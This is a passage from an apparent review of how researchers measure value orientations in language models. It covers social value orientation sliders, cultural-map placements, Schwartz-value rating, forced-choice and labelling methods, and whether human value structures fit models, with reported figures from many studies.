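*Culturally Grounded Personas* uses moral foundations theory, along with the cultural map, to characterise language-model personas. If the foundations aren't distinct in a given country, though, five separate scores for a persona from that country suggest more detail than the human data support.

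### Social value orientation

Social value orientation is the weight a person gives to someone else's outcome relative to their own. Psychologists use it to explain why people often depart from narrow self-interest. They measure it with choices about money or points, so the result includes the rate at which a person trades their own outcome for someone else's, which Schwartz's circle lacks.

A person chooses any point on a circle of radius 50 centred at (50, 50), where the horizontal coordinate is her own payoff and the vertical coordinate is the other person's. If she gives her own payoff weight *a* and the other's weight *b*, her best point lies in the direction (*a*, *b*) from the centre, at an angle of arctan(*b*/*a*). This angle is 0° for someone who cares only about her own payoff, 45° for someone who weights both payoffs equally, and 26.6° for someone who gives the other's payoff half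 the weight of her own.

Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, replaced the circle with six sliders, each of which runs between two pairs of payoffs. They calculate the angle from a person's average choices:

SVO = arctan((mean payoff to other − 50) / (mean payoff to self − 50)).

The table gives the ends of each slider, with the chooser's payoff first, and the choices of two ideal types. The altruist always maximises the other's payoff, and the individualist always maximises her own.

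| Ends of the slider | Altruist | Individualist |
|---|---|---|
| 85/85 and 85/15 | 85/85 | 85/85 (indifferent) |
| 85/15 and 100/50 | 100/50 | 100/50 |
| 50/100 and 85/85 | 50/100 | 85/85 |
| 50/100 and 85/15 | 50/100 | 85/15 |
| 100/50 and 50/100 | 50/100 | 100/50 |
| 100/50 and 85/85 | 85/85 | 100/50 |
| Average | 70/86.67 | 92.5/55.83 |

The altruist's angle is arctan(36.67/20) = 61.39°, and the individualist's is arctan(5.83/42.5) = 7.82°. The individualist gets 85 on the first slider whatever she chooses, and if she had given the other person 15 there, her angle would have been −7.82°. The altruist doesn't reach 90° because the six sliders cover only part of the circle.

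Murphy and colleagues placed the boundaries between categories halfway between neighbouring ideal types. A person who maximises the joint payoff scores between 37.09° and 52.91°, and a perfect competitor, who maximises their lead over the other person, scores −16.26°. The boundary between individualists and prosocials is therefore (7.82° + 37.09°)/2, or about 22.45°.

| Category | Angle |
|---|---|
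| Altruistic | above 57.15° |
| Prosocial | 22.45° to 57.15° |
| Individualistic | −12.04° to 22.45° |
| Competitive | below −12.04° |

A slider answer is itself an action that affects two people. In the original tests, researchers picked some choices by lottery and paid them out in real money. An agent's decision to hand over a unit of resources has the same form, since the agent loses something and someone else gains. A designer can therefore compare the two without first deciding which acts a word like "caring" refers to. For example, *Beyond Self-Interest* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) restricts its agents to actions that keep a similar angle within a set range.

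The angle is fairly stable in people. Murphy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.915 between two tests taken a week apart by 46 participants. *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure* (Frei, Wehrli and colleagues, 2025) reports rank correlations of 0.64 after two years and 0.58 after four among online workers in the United States. Their average angle was 23.86°, just inside the prosocial range, but the scores peaked near 10° and 35°. A simulated population in which every agent had the average angle would leave out both of these large groups.

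Even so, the angle predicts single decisions only weakly. In one test, 100 people played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Their angles correlated with cooperation at 0.239, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in their choices. Those choices probably also depend on what each player expects the other to do, which the sliders don't measure.

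The six sliders are also less precise than an angle with two decimals suggests. If two people each maximise a weighted sum of the payoffs, and one counts the other person's payoff at half her own while the other counts it at nine tenths, they will make the same six choices and both score 37.09°. A person who dislikes inequality scores almost the same, 37.48°, for a different reason. Murphy and colleagues added nine optional sliders to separate that motive from a wish to maximise the joint payoff. The sliders also don't distinguish benevolence from universalism, because the recipient is typically an anonymous stranger, and they don't measure tradition, security or self-direction.

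### Similar names, different measurements

| Theory | Unit | Dimensions | Instrument | Predicted conflicts | Typical use with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's basic values | Person | 10 or 19 values in a circle | Schwartz Value Survey; PVQ | Between values on opposite sides | Value prompts; value profiles |
| Inglehart-Welzel | Country, sometimes person | 2 axes | 10 indicators from the WVS | Only between the two poles of an axis | Placing a model among countries |
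| Hofstede | Country | 6 dimensions | Values Survey Module | Only between the two poles of a dimension | Testing knowledge of countries |
| Moral foundations | Person | 5 foundations, 6 in the 2023 revision | Moral Foundations Questionnaire | No fixed pattern; foundations can clash in a particular case | Describing personas |
| Social value orientation | Person | 1 angle | Choices between payoffs | Own payoff against the other's, at a stated price | Rules for sharing and cooperation |

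A designer can't directly convert a score from one row into a score from another, even where the names match. Schwartz limits tradition to cultural and religious customs, but the traditional pole of the cultural map also includes national pride, respect for authority, obedience in children and rejection of abortion. Obedience is closer to what Schwartz calls conformity, and a view on abortion is an attitude rather than a value. A devout woman who keeps every fast, feels no national pride and thinks abortion is sometimes justifiable could score high on Schwartz's tradition and fall near the middle of the map.

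Independence is just as hard to match between the two schemes. Schwartz places it under self-direction. The map counts it towards the secular-rational pole, through the question about what children should learn, and not towards self-expression, where one might expect it. Self-expression includes happiness and trust in other people, which aren't values in Schwartz's sense.

"Individualist" has two unrelated meanings. In Hofstede's work, it describes a country where ties between people are loose and people value personal time and interesting work. On the slider measure, it describes someone who maximises her own payoff. If a prompt says that an agent comes from an individualist culture and the agent then refuses to share food, the backbone model may have used the second meaning instead of the first.

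### Where language models fall on the cultural map

Most attempts to place models among human populations use the Inglehart-Welzel map. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, first released in 2023 and later extended to newer models, Tao, Viberg and colleagues put the map's ten questions to five of OpenAI's GPT models. They told each model to answer as an average human being, varied the wording of that instruction for all but the oldest model, and averaged the results. All five models came out close to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The nearest country to GPT-4o was Finland, 0.20 map units away, and the farthest was Jordan, at 4.10. All five leaned towards self-expression, but their positions on the traditional-secular axis differed.

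Tao and colleagues then told the models to answer as a person born and living in a particular country. For GPT-4o, this reduced the average distance between the model's positions and the countries' real positions from 2.42 to 1.57. Jordan's distance fell to 0.36, but Finland's rose from 0.20 to 2.43. Mentioning Finland in the prompt may have led the model to exaggerate what it associates with the country.

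The lean towards self-expression has since reappeared in a more varied set of models. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) tested twelve, including Chinese models and one built for Arabic speakers. Ten were in the self-expression half of the map. The other two refused too many questions to be placed on it. Llama 3.1 8B wouldn't answer questions about homosexuality or abortion, and the Arabic-oriented AceGPT wouldn't answer about national pride.

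Their exact positions were much less certain. Changing the tone of the instruction from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model, Mistral 7B, by 2.4 units, which is comparable to the distance between some countries. Nguyen and Ahmad also calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model *m* and question *q*:

NSR(*m*, *q*) = (*σ*_seed + *σ*_prompt) / *σ*_culture.

The first term is the spread of a model's answers when the same prompt is repeated, the second is the spread across 30 wordings, and the denominator is the spread between the models' average answers. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 pairs (42 per cent). This is good evidence against ranking models by their coordinates, but weaker evidence against the shared lean towards self-expression, because the denominator compares models with one another and not with countries. If all models gave nearly the same answer, the ratio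 could be large even if they were all far from Jordan.

The newest placement on the map, by Daryani and colleagues in September 2026, covers Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus. They asked each model to estimate what share of a population would choose each response option. They also calculated coordinates differently, so their distances can't be compared with the earlier ones. On their scale, countries lie an average of 0.40 units from the centre of the map.

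When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the models' estimates were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from the positions of the 40 countries in the study. Placing every country at the centre of the map would have been more accurate. Naming the country reduced the error to between 0.15 (Gemini) and 0.24 (Qwen). Of the four models, all but Gemini still placed countries too far towards self-expression. Four of the five least accurate placements were in East and Southeast Asia, with Thailand the worst. The estimates were also somewhat out of date. The survey wave that best matched a model's estimate was on average 4.5 years older than the latest one for Gemini and 7.0 years older for Claude, and naming the year in the prompt barely helped.

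Models also seem to store some information internally about how countries' values differ. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared the internal states that the names of 43 countries produce in three models. The distances between these states correlated with the countries' distances in the WVS at 0.28 to 0.52, while geographic distance alone correlated with WVS distance at 0.25.

A model can therefore contain roughly accurate information about where Thailand lies on the map and still give self-expressive answers when the prompt doesn't mention Thailand. If the prompt tells the model to answer as an average human being, it is unclear whether the researcher is measuring that information or the model's default answers. The results also depend on the theory used. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4's answers to Hofstede's questionnaire matched Chinese values better than American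 ones, whereas Tao and colleagues found GPT-4 nearest to Australia, Iceland and New Zealand on the cultural map.

### How presentation changes the scores

Khan and colleagues argue that such scores often reflect how a researcher presents the questions. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the response options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

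The effect also appeared in a task that didn't ask about values directly. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite job applications to express opposite poles of Hofstede's dimensions, and asked the models which applicants they preferred. Requiring an explanation before the rating strongly changed the preference between long-term and short-term orientation, but made almost no difference for power distance.

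In another test, GPT-4o compared the value of lives in different countries. It appeared to value some nationalities above others on a four-point scale without a neutral option, but chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale. A study that used only the four-point scale would have reported a ranking of nationalities that the model gave only when it had no neutral option.

Wang found one way that format produces such errors. For most questions in the main experiment, the prompt gave the response scale only as a range of numbers, and on some of those questions the models ranked countries in reverse order. Describing the two ends of the scale in words removed the reversal. The models apparently contained some information about the countries but applied the scale backwards.

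Khan and colleagues also doubted that prompts can make a model represent a culture. Across the 180 questions, the models' answers under a country prompt were about six times as far from people's answers as answers from people in different countries were from each other. Optimising the prompt reduced the ratio to 1.94. Daryani and colleagues got much better results with country names, possibly because they used newer models, but they also set an easier task, with ten indicators and estimates averaged over ten runs. They cite earlier work in which estimates of this kind barely changed when researchers reworded the prompt. Khan and colleagues say their results don't make such evaluations invalid in principle.

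Daryani and colleagues set the task of estimating how a whole population would answer, which is also further from what an agent does. An agent has to act as one person, and knowing that a fifth of a population would give a certain answer doesn't show whether a particular villager would.

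## How a language model's value orientation is measured

A language model's answers may favour some values over others even when nobody has told it which country or person to represent. To measure this tendency, called its value orientation, researchers turn the model's output into a score for each value. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) treats such scores as summaries of systematic patterns in a model's responses and makes no claim about an underlying psychological state. The patterns vary with the method, so the same model can appear to have different priorities in different tests.

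| Method | Input | Output | Score for a value | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | A portrait or statement | A number | Average over the items for that value, often centred | Wording and answer format shift the scores |
| Advice question | "Should I …?" | Free text | Average of a judge's ratings of how far each answer leans towards yes | Advice for a user counts as the model's own priority |
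| Forced choice | A dilemma between two values | A or B | Share of dilemmas in which the value wins | A slight preference looks like a strong one |
| Labelled text | Any question or task | Free text | Labels from people or a classifier | Labellers disagree, and the topic limits which values can appear |
| Cooperative scenario | A situation involving other agents | A decision | Share of decisions that favour the value | Strategy looks like a value |

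### Rating scales and advice questions

The simplest method is to give the model a questionnaire written for people. The model rates the portraits in the PVQ, and the researcher scores its answers like a person's. Khan and colleagues showed how much the order and format of the options can affect the answers. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) likewise reports large differences after changes to the prompt or options that preserved their meaning. The most stable method in that comparison calculates the probability the model assigns to each possible answer, rather than using a written answer.

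In *ValueBench*, Ren, Ye and colleagues (2024) object to asking a chatbot to rate itself, because users rarely do this and many models refuse, replying that as an AI they have no such traits. They collected items from 44 psychological questionnaires, including the 40-item PVQ, and had a language model turn them into requests for advice. For example, "I enjoy having a clear structured mode of life" becomes a question about whether the user should live that way. The tested model answers freely, and GPT-4 Turbo rates the answer from 0 (leaning towards no) to 10 (leaning towards yes). The score for a value is the average rating over its items, with ratings subtracted from 10 for items that oppose the value.

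Human annotators agreed with GPT-4 Turbo's relative scores in 80 per cent of randomly sampled cases. GPT-4 Turbo was also one of the six models tested, so it scored its own answers, and 80 per cent agreement does not rule out some bias towards them.

The advice format is closer to how people use chatbots, but it also changes the question. In the PVQ, respondents judge whether they resemble someone who wants to be successful, while in the advice version the model judges whether the user should try to be successful. A careers adviser with no ambition of her own can sensibly recommend that a client pursue success. Ren and colleagues give an example in which a model's rating of a statement was inconsistent with its advice on the same matter. They prefer the advice as more practically relevant, which is reasonable for judging a chatbot's influence on users. It is less clear that advice is the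 better guide to what an agent will do with its own food.

### Forced choices

A model can give every value a favorable rating, and it can recommend ambition to one user and kindness to the next. Forced choices prevent this. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) uses prompts that require the model to make an immediate, binding choice between two options without offering a compromise or calling both important.

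In an invented example, a model's answers to the PVQ-RR average 5.5 on benevolence, 5.2 on achievement and 4.2 over all items. Subtracting the overall average gives centred scores of +1.3 for benevolence and +1.0 for achievement, both high. The researcher then gives the model 20 dilemmas between the two values. In one, a user has an interview the next day for a job she has always wanted, and a sick friend wants company that evening. If the model always picks the value it rated higher, it will choose benevolence all 20 times. A model that rated achievement at 1.5 would do the same, so the forced choices don't distinguish a model that endorses achievement from one that rejects it. The ratings, in turn, give little indication of how one-sided the choices will be.

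When all ten values are compared in pairs, each is paired with nine others. If a model's choices follow a strict ranking, the top value wins against all nine, the second against eight, and so on. If benevolence ranks second and achievement third, their win rates are 89 per cent (8/9) and 78 per cent (7/9), even though achievement always loses to benevolence. If each pair comes up equally often, the ten win rates always average 50 per cent. As with centring, some values must therefore score low, even if the model would rate all ten highly.

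*Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (Lee, 2026), a working paper, uses win rates to compare eight models. Its 45 pairs of values, seven professional fields, three levels of severity and three time limits make 2,835 conditions. Each model faced five dilemmas per condition, or 14,175 in all. Unusually, the models wrote the dilemmas themselves before choosing, because Lee reasoned that a story written in advance might present one option more sympathetically. But a model can do that too, and then its choice partly reflects how it told the story. Because each model wrote its own dilemmas, no two models answered quite the same questions.

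Over the whole benchmark, which also tests preferences between kinds of evidence and sources, all five versions of a condition led to the same choice in 57 to 69 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The choices are more stable than these figures suggest, since even a model that picked its favoured option nine times out of ten would make five identical choices in only 59 per cent of conditions (0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵). When Lee repeated some of the prompts three to four weeks later, the models made the same choice 92 to 99 per cent of the time. Most of the inconsistency therefore seems to come from the details of the story rather than from chance.

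A more serious problem for any ranking is that a model's choices can be circular. A model might favour conformity over stimulation, stimulation over tradition, and tradition over conformity. Each value then wins one of its two comparisons, so the win rates look the same as those of a model that chose at random. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) found such cycles among Schwartz's values in nearly all the models it covers.

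One way to check whether a ranking describes a model is to use it for prediction. In *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, each value *i* has a strength *θᵢ*, estimated from 90 per cent of a model's choices with the Bradley-Terry formula,

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *θⱼ*)).

The strengths then predict the remaining choices, where guessing would be right half the time. They correctly predicted 88.1 per cent of Grok-4's choices and 85.6 per cent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but only 63.9 per cent of GPT-4o's and 62.4 per cent of o4-mini's. A low figure means that the ranking is of little use for predicting a model's next choice. The model may still have a consistent ranking, because choices between values of nearly equal strength are hard to predict even when the formula is correct. Sorting tasks, such as the one in *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026), also measure relative priorities,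 but with many statements at once.

### Labelling values in free text

Most tests rely on short or multiple-choice answers, and *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) questions whether their results carry over to the longer answers that people usually want. The alternative is to label the values expressed in the model's ordinary writing.

Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Value FULCRA*, labelled 5,000 responses to 2,500 questions, most of them written to provoke harmful answers. They divided the ten basic values into 58 specific items. For each item, GPT-4 marked a response as +1 if it clearly served the item, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if there was no obvious connection. GPT-4 did this with five prompts, and the majority label was kept. Three people with master's degrees in psychology then revised the labels on which the five versions agreed least. Each response ends up with ten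 numbers, one for each basic value, and each number is −1, 0 or +1. When people and GPT-4 labelled 200 responses from scratch, GPT-4 agreed with itself across prompts about as much as people agreed with each other. Both agreement scores were around 0.65 for the 58 items and 0.72 for the ten values.

The choice of questions limits what such labels can show. For example, one question is how much hitmen cost, and a response that warns the user about the law gives a labeller reason to mark security and conformity but hardly any reason to mark hedonism. Yao and colleagues often found security, conformity and benevolence, and seldom found hedonism and stimulation, but other questions might have produced a different balance. In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Anthropic's researchers studied real conversations instead of responses to deliberately provocative questions, although users' requests still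 influence which values come up.

Achievement scored even higher than the social values in Value FULCRA, and Yao and colleagues connect this result with the models' success at completing tasks. But Schwartz defines achievement as a motive, the wish for personal success, while the label here describes the quality of the work. A competent answer about tax forms does not show that wish, and a human clerk could give the same answer out of benevolence or conformity.

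Classifiers may also recognise some values better than others. In *How Well Can a Large Language Model Infer the Value Representations*, one model described a value in the context of a relationship and another tried to infer the value. Recognition was high overall, but self-enhancement was the hardest to identify, especially in relationships based on sharing. If labelled text scores low on self-enhancement values such as power or achievement, this could therefore be partly because the classifier missed them.

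### How far labellers agree

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values?*, measured how much people disagree about the values in a text. They had 1,079 Americans rate, from 0 to 6, how strongly posts from the social network X expressed each of Schwartz's 19 narrower values. The raters first completed a training exercise and passed a short test. Each rated 30 of the 5,211 posts, and a typical post had six raters. Everyone who rated "Not all disabilities are visible!" agreed that it strongly expresses concern for all people and doesn't express tradition, but they disagreed about humility.

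Epstein and colleagues measured agreement by calculating the rank correlation between two raters' rankings of the 19 values in the same post. The correlation reaches 1 when the rankings are identical.

| Comparison with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts with high agreement | 0.294 |
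| A model adjusted to that person's earlier ratings | 0.334 |

The figures somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, as Epstein and colleagues acknowledge. Most ratings are 0, and if two people each see only one value in a post, and not the same one, their correlation is slightly negative even though they agree that the other 17 are absent. The comparison between rows is more informative. GPT-4o without extra training agreed with people less than people agreed with each other, and even the best model's correlation was far from 1.

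Benevolence was among the values raters disagreed on most. On average, a person's rating differed from the other raters' by 1.62 points for caring and 1.51 for dependability, the two parts of benevolence, but by only 0.65 for dominance. Some of that gap may arise because few posts express dominance, which leaves little to disagree about. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and dominance, people's own values helped predict whether they would see the value in a post. If a researcher asks two assistants to label an agent's messages, the labels may therefore partly reflect the assistants' own values.

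### Does the Schwartz circle help a classifier?

If neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones conflict, a classifier that uses their circular order might make fewer mistakes. Yeste and Rosso tested this in *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) on sentences that people had labelled with the 19 values. They placed the values at equal intervals around a circle and compared the correct order with a random one.

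They first used the circle in training, penalizing the model for assigning probability to values far from the correct label. The average F1 score, which combines missed labels and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.2934 without a circle, 0.2949 with a random circle and 0.2958 with Schwartz's. These differences are within the variation between training runs. The random circle also reduced errors far from the correct value at least as much as Schwartz's did.

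Yeste and Rosso then changed only the last step of the trained classifier, in which it chooses a set of labels. The new rule favours combinations of neighbouring values and discourages combinations of opposites. With Schwartz's order, a measure of incoherence fell from 0.5634 to 0.5480, while a random order reduced it only to 0.5625. F1 hardly changed, as the selection rule required. The gain was consistent, but the new rule altered the labels of only about 2.5 per cent of sentences.

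The gain is also measured by a standard taken from the theory. The measure of incoherence depends on distances around Schwartz's circle, so a rule based on the same distances has an advantage over one based on a random circle. The result shows that the labels became more consistent with the theory, but not that they captured more of the values people saw in the sentences. Describing the circle in a prompt to Qwen2.5-72B also made its labels more coherent, but the model assigned 1.50 values per sentence instead of 1.07, and its F1 fell slightly, from 0.2430 to 0.2396.

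### Choices in cooperative scenarios

For simulated societies, the most relevant measurements are of decisions that involve others. In *CoopValue*, Tang and Yeh (2026) wrote 1,778 scenarios in which two of the ten values conflict, about 40 for each of the 45 possible pairs. The scenarios involve several agents whose cooperation is reciprocal (help goes both ways), coopetitive (partners are also rivals) or altruistic (one side helps without return). Tang and Yeh compared 24 models from eight families across these settings. They conclude that researchers should assess value preferences in interactive settings as well as in single-model dilemmas, because the context of cooperation can influence those preferences.

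The distinction between kinds of cooperation matters because the same act can have different motives. If R1, the villager from the earlier example, gives food to a neighbour who will return the favour next week, the gift may serve R1's own security. If the neighbour is about to leave for good, that explanation is much weaker. A test that pooled both cases would count a good trading strategy as benevolence. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) moves closer to testing action by having an agent carry out tasks in software environments with built-in conflicts between two values.

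### The usual profile and the models of 2026

Models from 2023 and 2024 are usually described as scoring highest on universalism, benevolence, conformity and security, and lowest on power and achievement, but the evidence is uneven. All six models that Ren and colleagues tested scored high on universalism, benevolence, security and also self-direction, and much lower on power. Conformity was common in Value FULCRA, but so was achievement.

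Ren and colleagues suggest that the similarity between models may come from the preferences of the people who rate answers during training. This is less certain because, by their account, the two Mistral models they included were not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the stage that uses such ratings to adjust a model. Those models had still learned from example answers written to reflect social norms. *The Staircase of Ethics* proposes another cause, the frequency of altruistic values in the training text. Neither explanation has much direct evidence.

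Lee's results from March and April 2026 confirm the core of the profile in newer models. Universalism and security were the top two values in seven of the eight models, with benevolence third. Grok 4.1 Fast instead put self-direction second and power fifth. Hedonism ranked last in six models and power in the other two. Lee gives the full ranking for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose win rates in particular fields show how much the middle of the profile depends on the subject.

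| Value | All fields | Defence | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 92.2% | 96.5% | 94.3% |
| Security | 77.7% | 84.4% | 68.4% |
| Benevolence | 70.9% | 75.2% | 60.5% |
| Self-direction | 64.3% | 43.7% | 72.8% |
| Tradition | 45.4% | 49.3% | 50.8% |
| Conformity | 43.8% | 60.0% | 33.8% |
| Achievement | 37.7% | 37.7% | 26.9% |
| Stimulation | 32.3% | 22.1% | 39.2% |
| Hedonism | 28.2% | 17.7% | 49.4% |
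| Power | 5.3% | 11.9% | 2.5% |

Conformity is therefore not a high priority for this model overall, though it beats most other values in defence. Other models changed more. For Grok, Power won 65.9 per cent of its contests in defence, compared with 42.8 per cent overall. Most of the eight models were small or fast versions, so the largest models of 2026 might differ.

All eight models put universalism above benevolence, whereas people usually do the reverse. This may be due more to the dilemmas than to the models, because Schwartz limits benevolence to people one is close to, and a judge or a defence official mostly makes decisions about strangers.

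Models rank values differently again when the test uses everyday problems. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) took dilemmas from four advice forums on Reddit and sorted the values in them into four broad groups, which only partly match Schwartz's. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash all ranked benevolence and connection below each of the other three groups: achievement and impact, security and stability, and exploration and growth. The gap was widest for exploration and growth, ranging from 0.125 for GPT-4o to 0.199 for Gemini.

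This contradicts the usual profile only if advice reveals the adviser's own values. When a user asks whether to leave a friend who keeps letting her down, advice to leave favors her growth over the connection. It may also be the advice a benevolent friend would give, since the user is the person whose welfare is at stake in the conversation.

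## Whether human value categories fit language models

The correlations between a model's scores for different values test whether Schwartz's categories fit it, because his circle predicts which scores rise and fall together. Language models usually rank values in much the same order as people do, but this shows only that they share people's typical priorities. Any list of more and less attractive goals will produce a ranking, and a model's average scores could match the human ranking perfectly without showing the correlations the circle predicts.

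### Two tests on six models

Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, ran both tests on GPT-4, Gemini Pro and four open models. Each model answered all 57 items of the PVQ-RR in one session, 300 times for each of five prompts. Rozen and colleagues did this at two temperatures, 0 and 0.7 (the temperature controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words). The basic prompt contained only the questionnaire's instructions. The other four told the model whom to answer as:

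- someone with a particular title and surname, drawn from five ethnic groups;
- someone of a given age, gender, occupation and hobby;
- a character whom the model had described earlier in two or three sentences;
- a person who holds one named value, which Rozen and colleagues call a value anchor. The phrases came from a different questionnaire, for example "obeying all rules and laws".

The first test used centred scores to compare the models' rankings of the 19 values with the ranking in Schwartz and Cieciuch's 49 cultural groups. The rank correlation exceeded 0.8 for many combinations of model and prompt, though it was very low for GPT-4 with the basic prompt.

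For the second test, they used multidimensional scaling to map the values from the correlations between them, then rotated the map to fit the human one. They summed the squared distances between each value's positions on the two maps, so 0 would mean the maps were identical. The table gives the result at temperature 0, then at 0.7.

| Model | Basic | Value anchor | Demographic details | Character sketch | Name |
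|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.23 / 0.22 | 0.53 / 0.74 | 0.25 / 0.22 | 0.32 / 0.28 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.42 / 0.75 | 0.39 / 0.28 | 0.71 / 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 / 0.57 | 0.18 / 0.16 | 0.47 / 0.47 | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.60 / 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 / 0.44 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.29 / 0.22 | 0.37 / 0.40 | 0.45 / 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 / 0.82 | 0.10 / 0.11 | 0.19 / 0.16 | 0.39 / 0.32 | 0.23 / 0.12 |
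| Gemma 2 27B | – / 0.64 | 0.16 / 0.17 | – / 0.15 | 0.31 / 0.25 | 0.23 / 0.19 |

At temperature 0, the anchor prompt reduced GPT-4's distance from the human map from 0.92 to 0.23, and Gemini Pro's from 0.87 to 0.11. Other prompts sometimes did about as well. At temperature 0.7, character sketches matched the anchor prompt for GPT-4, demographic details did slightly better than it for Gemma 2 27B, and names alone came within 0.01 of it for Gemma 2 9B.

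A model can move closer to humans on one test and further away on the other. When Gemini Pro answered under various names at temperature 0, its ranking of values correlated with the human one at about 0.84 (calculated from the published ranks), and its map was 0.71 away from the human one. At temperature 0.7, it ranked the caring part of benevolence thirteenth and humility second, and the rank correlation fell to about 0.49, but the distance between the maps also fell, to 0.57.

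The poor results for the basic prompt are hard to interpret because correlations require differences between respondents. Repeating a single prompt 300 times produces answers that either hardly differ or differ because the model answers items for the same value inconsistently, which Rozen and colleagues also found. Rozen and colleagues conclude that a model isn't an individual with a coherent set of priorities. The inconsistent answers support this conclusion, but the lack of variation doesn't, because Schwartz's circle describes differences between people, and one person who filled in the questionnaire 300 times might not produce it either.

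### Why anchoring produces a circle

An anchor changes the scores of 18 values that the prompt doesn't mention. To see how, Rozen and colleagues arranged the values in their circular order, shifted each run's results so that the anchored value came first, and averaged the runs. Scores were highest for the anchored value, similarly high for its neighbours and lowest on the far side of the circle. The curve of average scores resembled a sine wave for every model except Gemma 2 9B.

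A curve of this shape is sufficient to produce the circle. Suppose that value *i* lies at angle *φᵢ*, that an anchor at angle *θ* gives it a centred score of *A* cos(*φᵢ* − *θ*), and that the anchors are spread evenly around the circle. Over all the anchors, each value then has a mean of 0 and a variance of *A*²/2, and values *i* and *j* have a covariance of (*A*²/2) cos(*φᵢ* − *φⱼ*). Dividing the covariance by the variance gives their correlation:

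*r* = cos(*φᵢ* − *φⱼ*).

From these correlations, multidimensional scaling would place the values on a perfect circle.

One might object that the experiment's design produced the result. The researchers took anchors from all around Schwartz's circle, and a model may simply give high scores to portraits that are close in meaning to the anchor. "Protecting the natural environment from destruction or pollution" means nearly the same as caring for nature, and it is closer in meaning to protecting the weak than to getting rich. Similarity of meaning and evenly spread anchors could then produce the whole map, even if the model makes no trade-off between goals.

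Taking the anchors from a different questionnaire rules out word-for-word matching but not this. Better evidence comes from the demographic prompts, which give an age, a job and a hobby but name no value. These prompts brought Gemma 2 27B within 0.15 of the human map and Llama 3.1 70B within 0.22, so at least some models can produce a roughly human pattern without anchors. These models may have relied on stereotypes about who values what, but stereotypes can contain real information about people. The demographic prompts worked much less well for GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, so the objection is stronger for those models.

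Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, tested a cruder kind of word association. They used data from an earlier study in which models listed words for their own values, and counted how often words for different Schwartz values appeared together. The pattern mostly contradicted the circle. This shows that words models list together don't necessarily belong to compatible values, but two phrases can be close in meaning without appearing in the same list. A more direct control would calculate how similar in meaning each portrait is to each anchor, without asking a model to play anyone, and draw a map from those similarities. If that map matched the human map as closely as the anchored models did, the anchoring results would be weak evidence of the models' priorities.

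Shared meaning presumably explains part of the human circle too, since people also give similar answers to similar sentences. But it explains the conflicts between values poorly. "Successful" and "caring" are not opposites in meaning, and Schwartz derives their conflict from what happens when people pursue both. In centred scores, a portrait that the model treats as irrelevant to its anchor can look much like one that it treats as opposed.

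### Categories taken from models' own texts

Ye and colleagues tried to derive a scheme of values from what models write, rather than test whether models fit a human one. They followed the psycho-lexical approach in psychology, which assumes that a language has words for the differences that matter to its speakers.

1. They collected models' responses from four datasets, and a language model extracted short statements that express a value.
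2. A second model named the values behind each statement. Removing near-duplicates reduced 1,183 different names to 123.
3. They formed 693 "subjects" by combining 33 models with 21 prompts.
4. Each subject answered 123 requests for advice, one written for each value. A third model then judged which values the answers supported or opposed.
5. Principal component analysis, a method similar to factor analysis, grouped values whose scores rose and fell together.

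The analysis produced five factors. Ye and colleagues also scored the same subjects on Schwartz's ten values, so the two schemes can be compared.

| Factor | Values most closely tied to it | Strongest correlation with a Schwartz value |
|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork | Benevolence, 0.645 |
| Risk-taking | Challenge, boldness, adventure | Security, −0.779 |
| Rule-following | Realism, order, responsibility | Security, 0.624 |
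| Self-competence | Confidence, impact, proactivity | Achievement, 0.655 |
| Rationality | Objectivity, reliance on evidence, logic | Universalism, 0.465 |

The first four overlap considerably with Schwartz's scheme. Risk-taking correlates positively with self-direction and stimulation and negatively with security, conformity and tradition, so it closely resembles the contrast between openness to change and conservation. Rationality stands out because it correlates below 0.5 with every Schwartz value. Ye and colleagues interpret this as a difference between models and people.

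The data don't fully support that conclusion. The study measured the 123 values only in models, and the same analysis of human writing might also find a rationality factor. Hedonism, power and universalism are also misfits by this standard, because they don't reach 0.5 with any of the five factors. Objectivity and logic may also describe a good answer rather than a goal the model pursues, which is the same problem that arose when competent answers were labelled as achievement.

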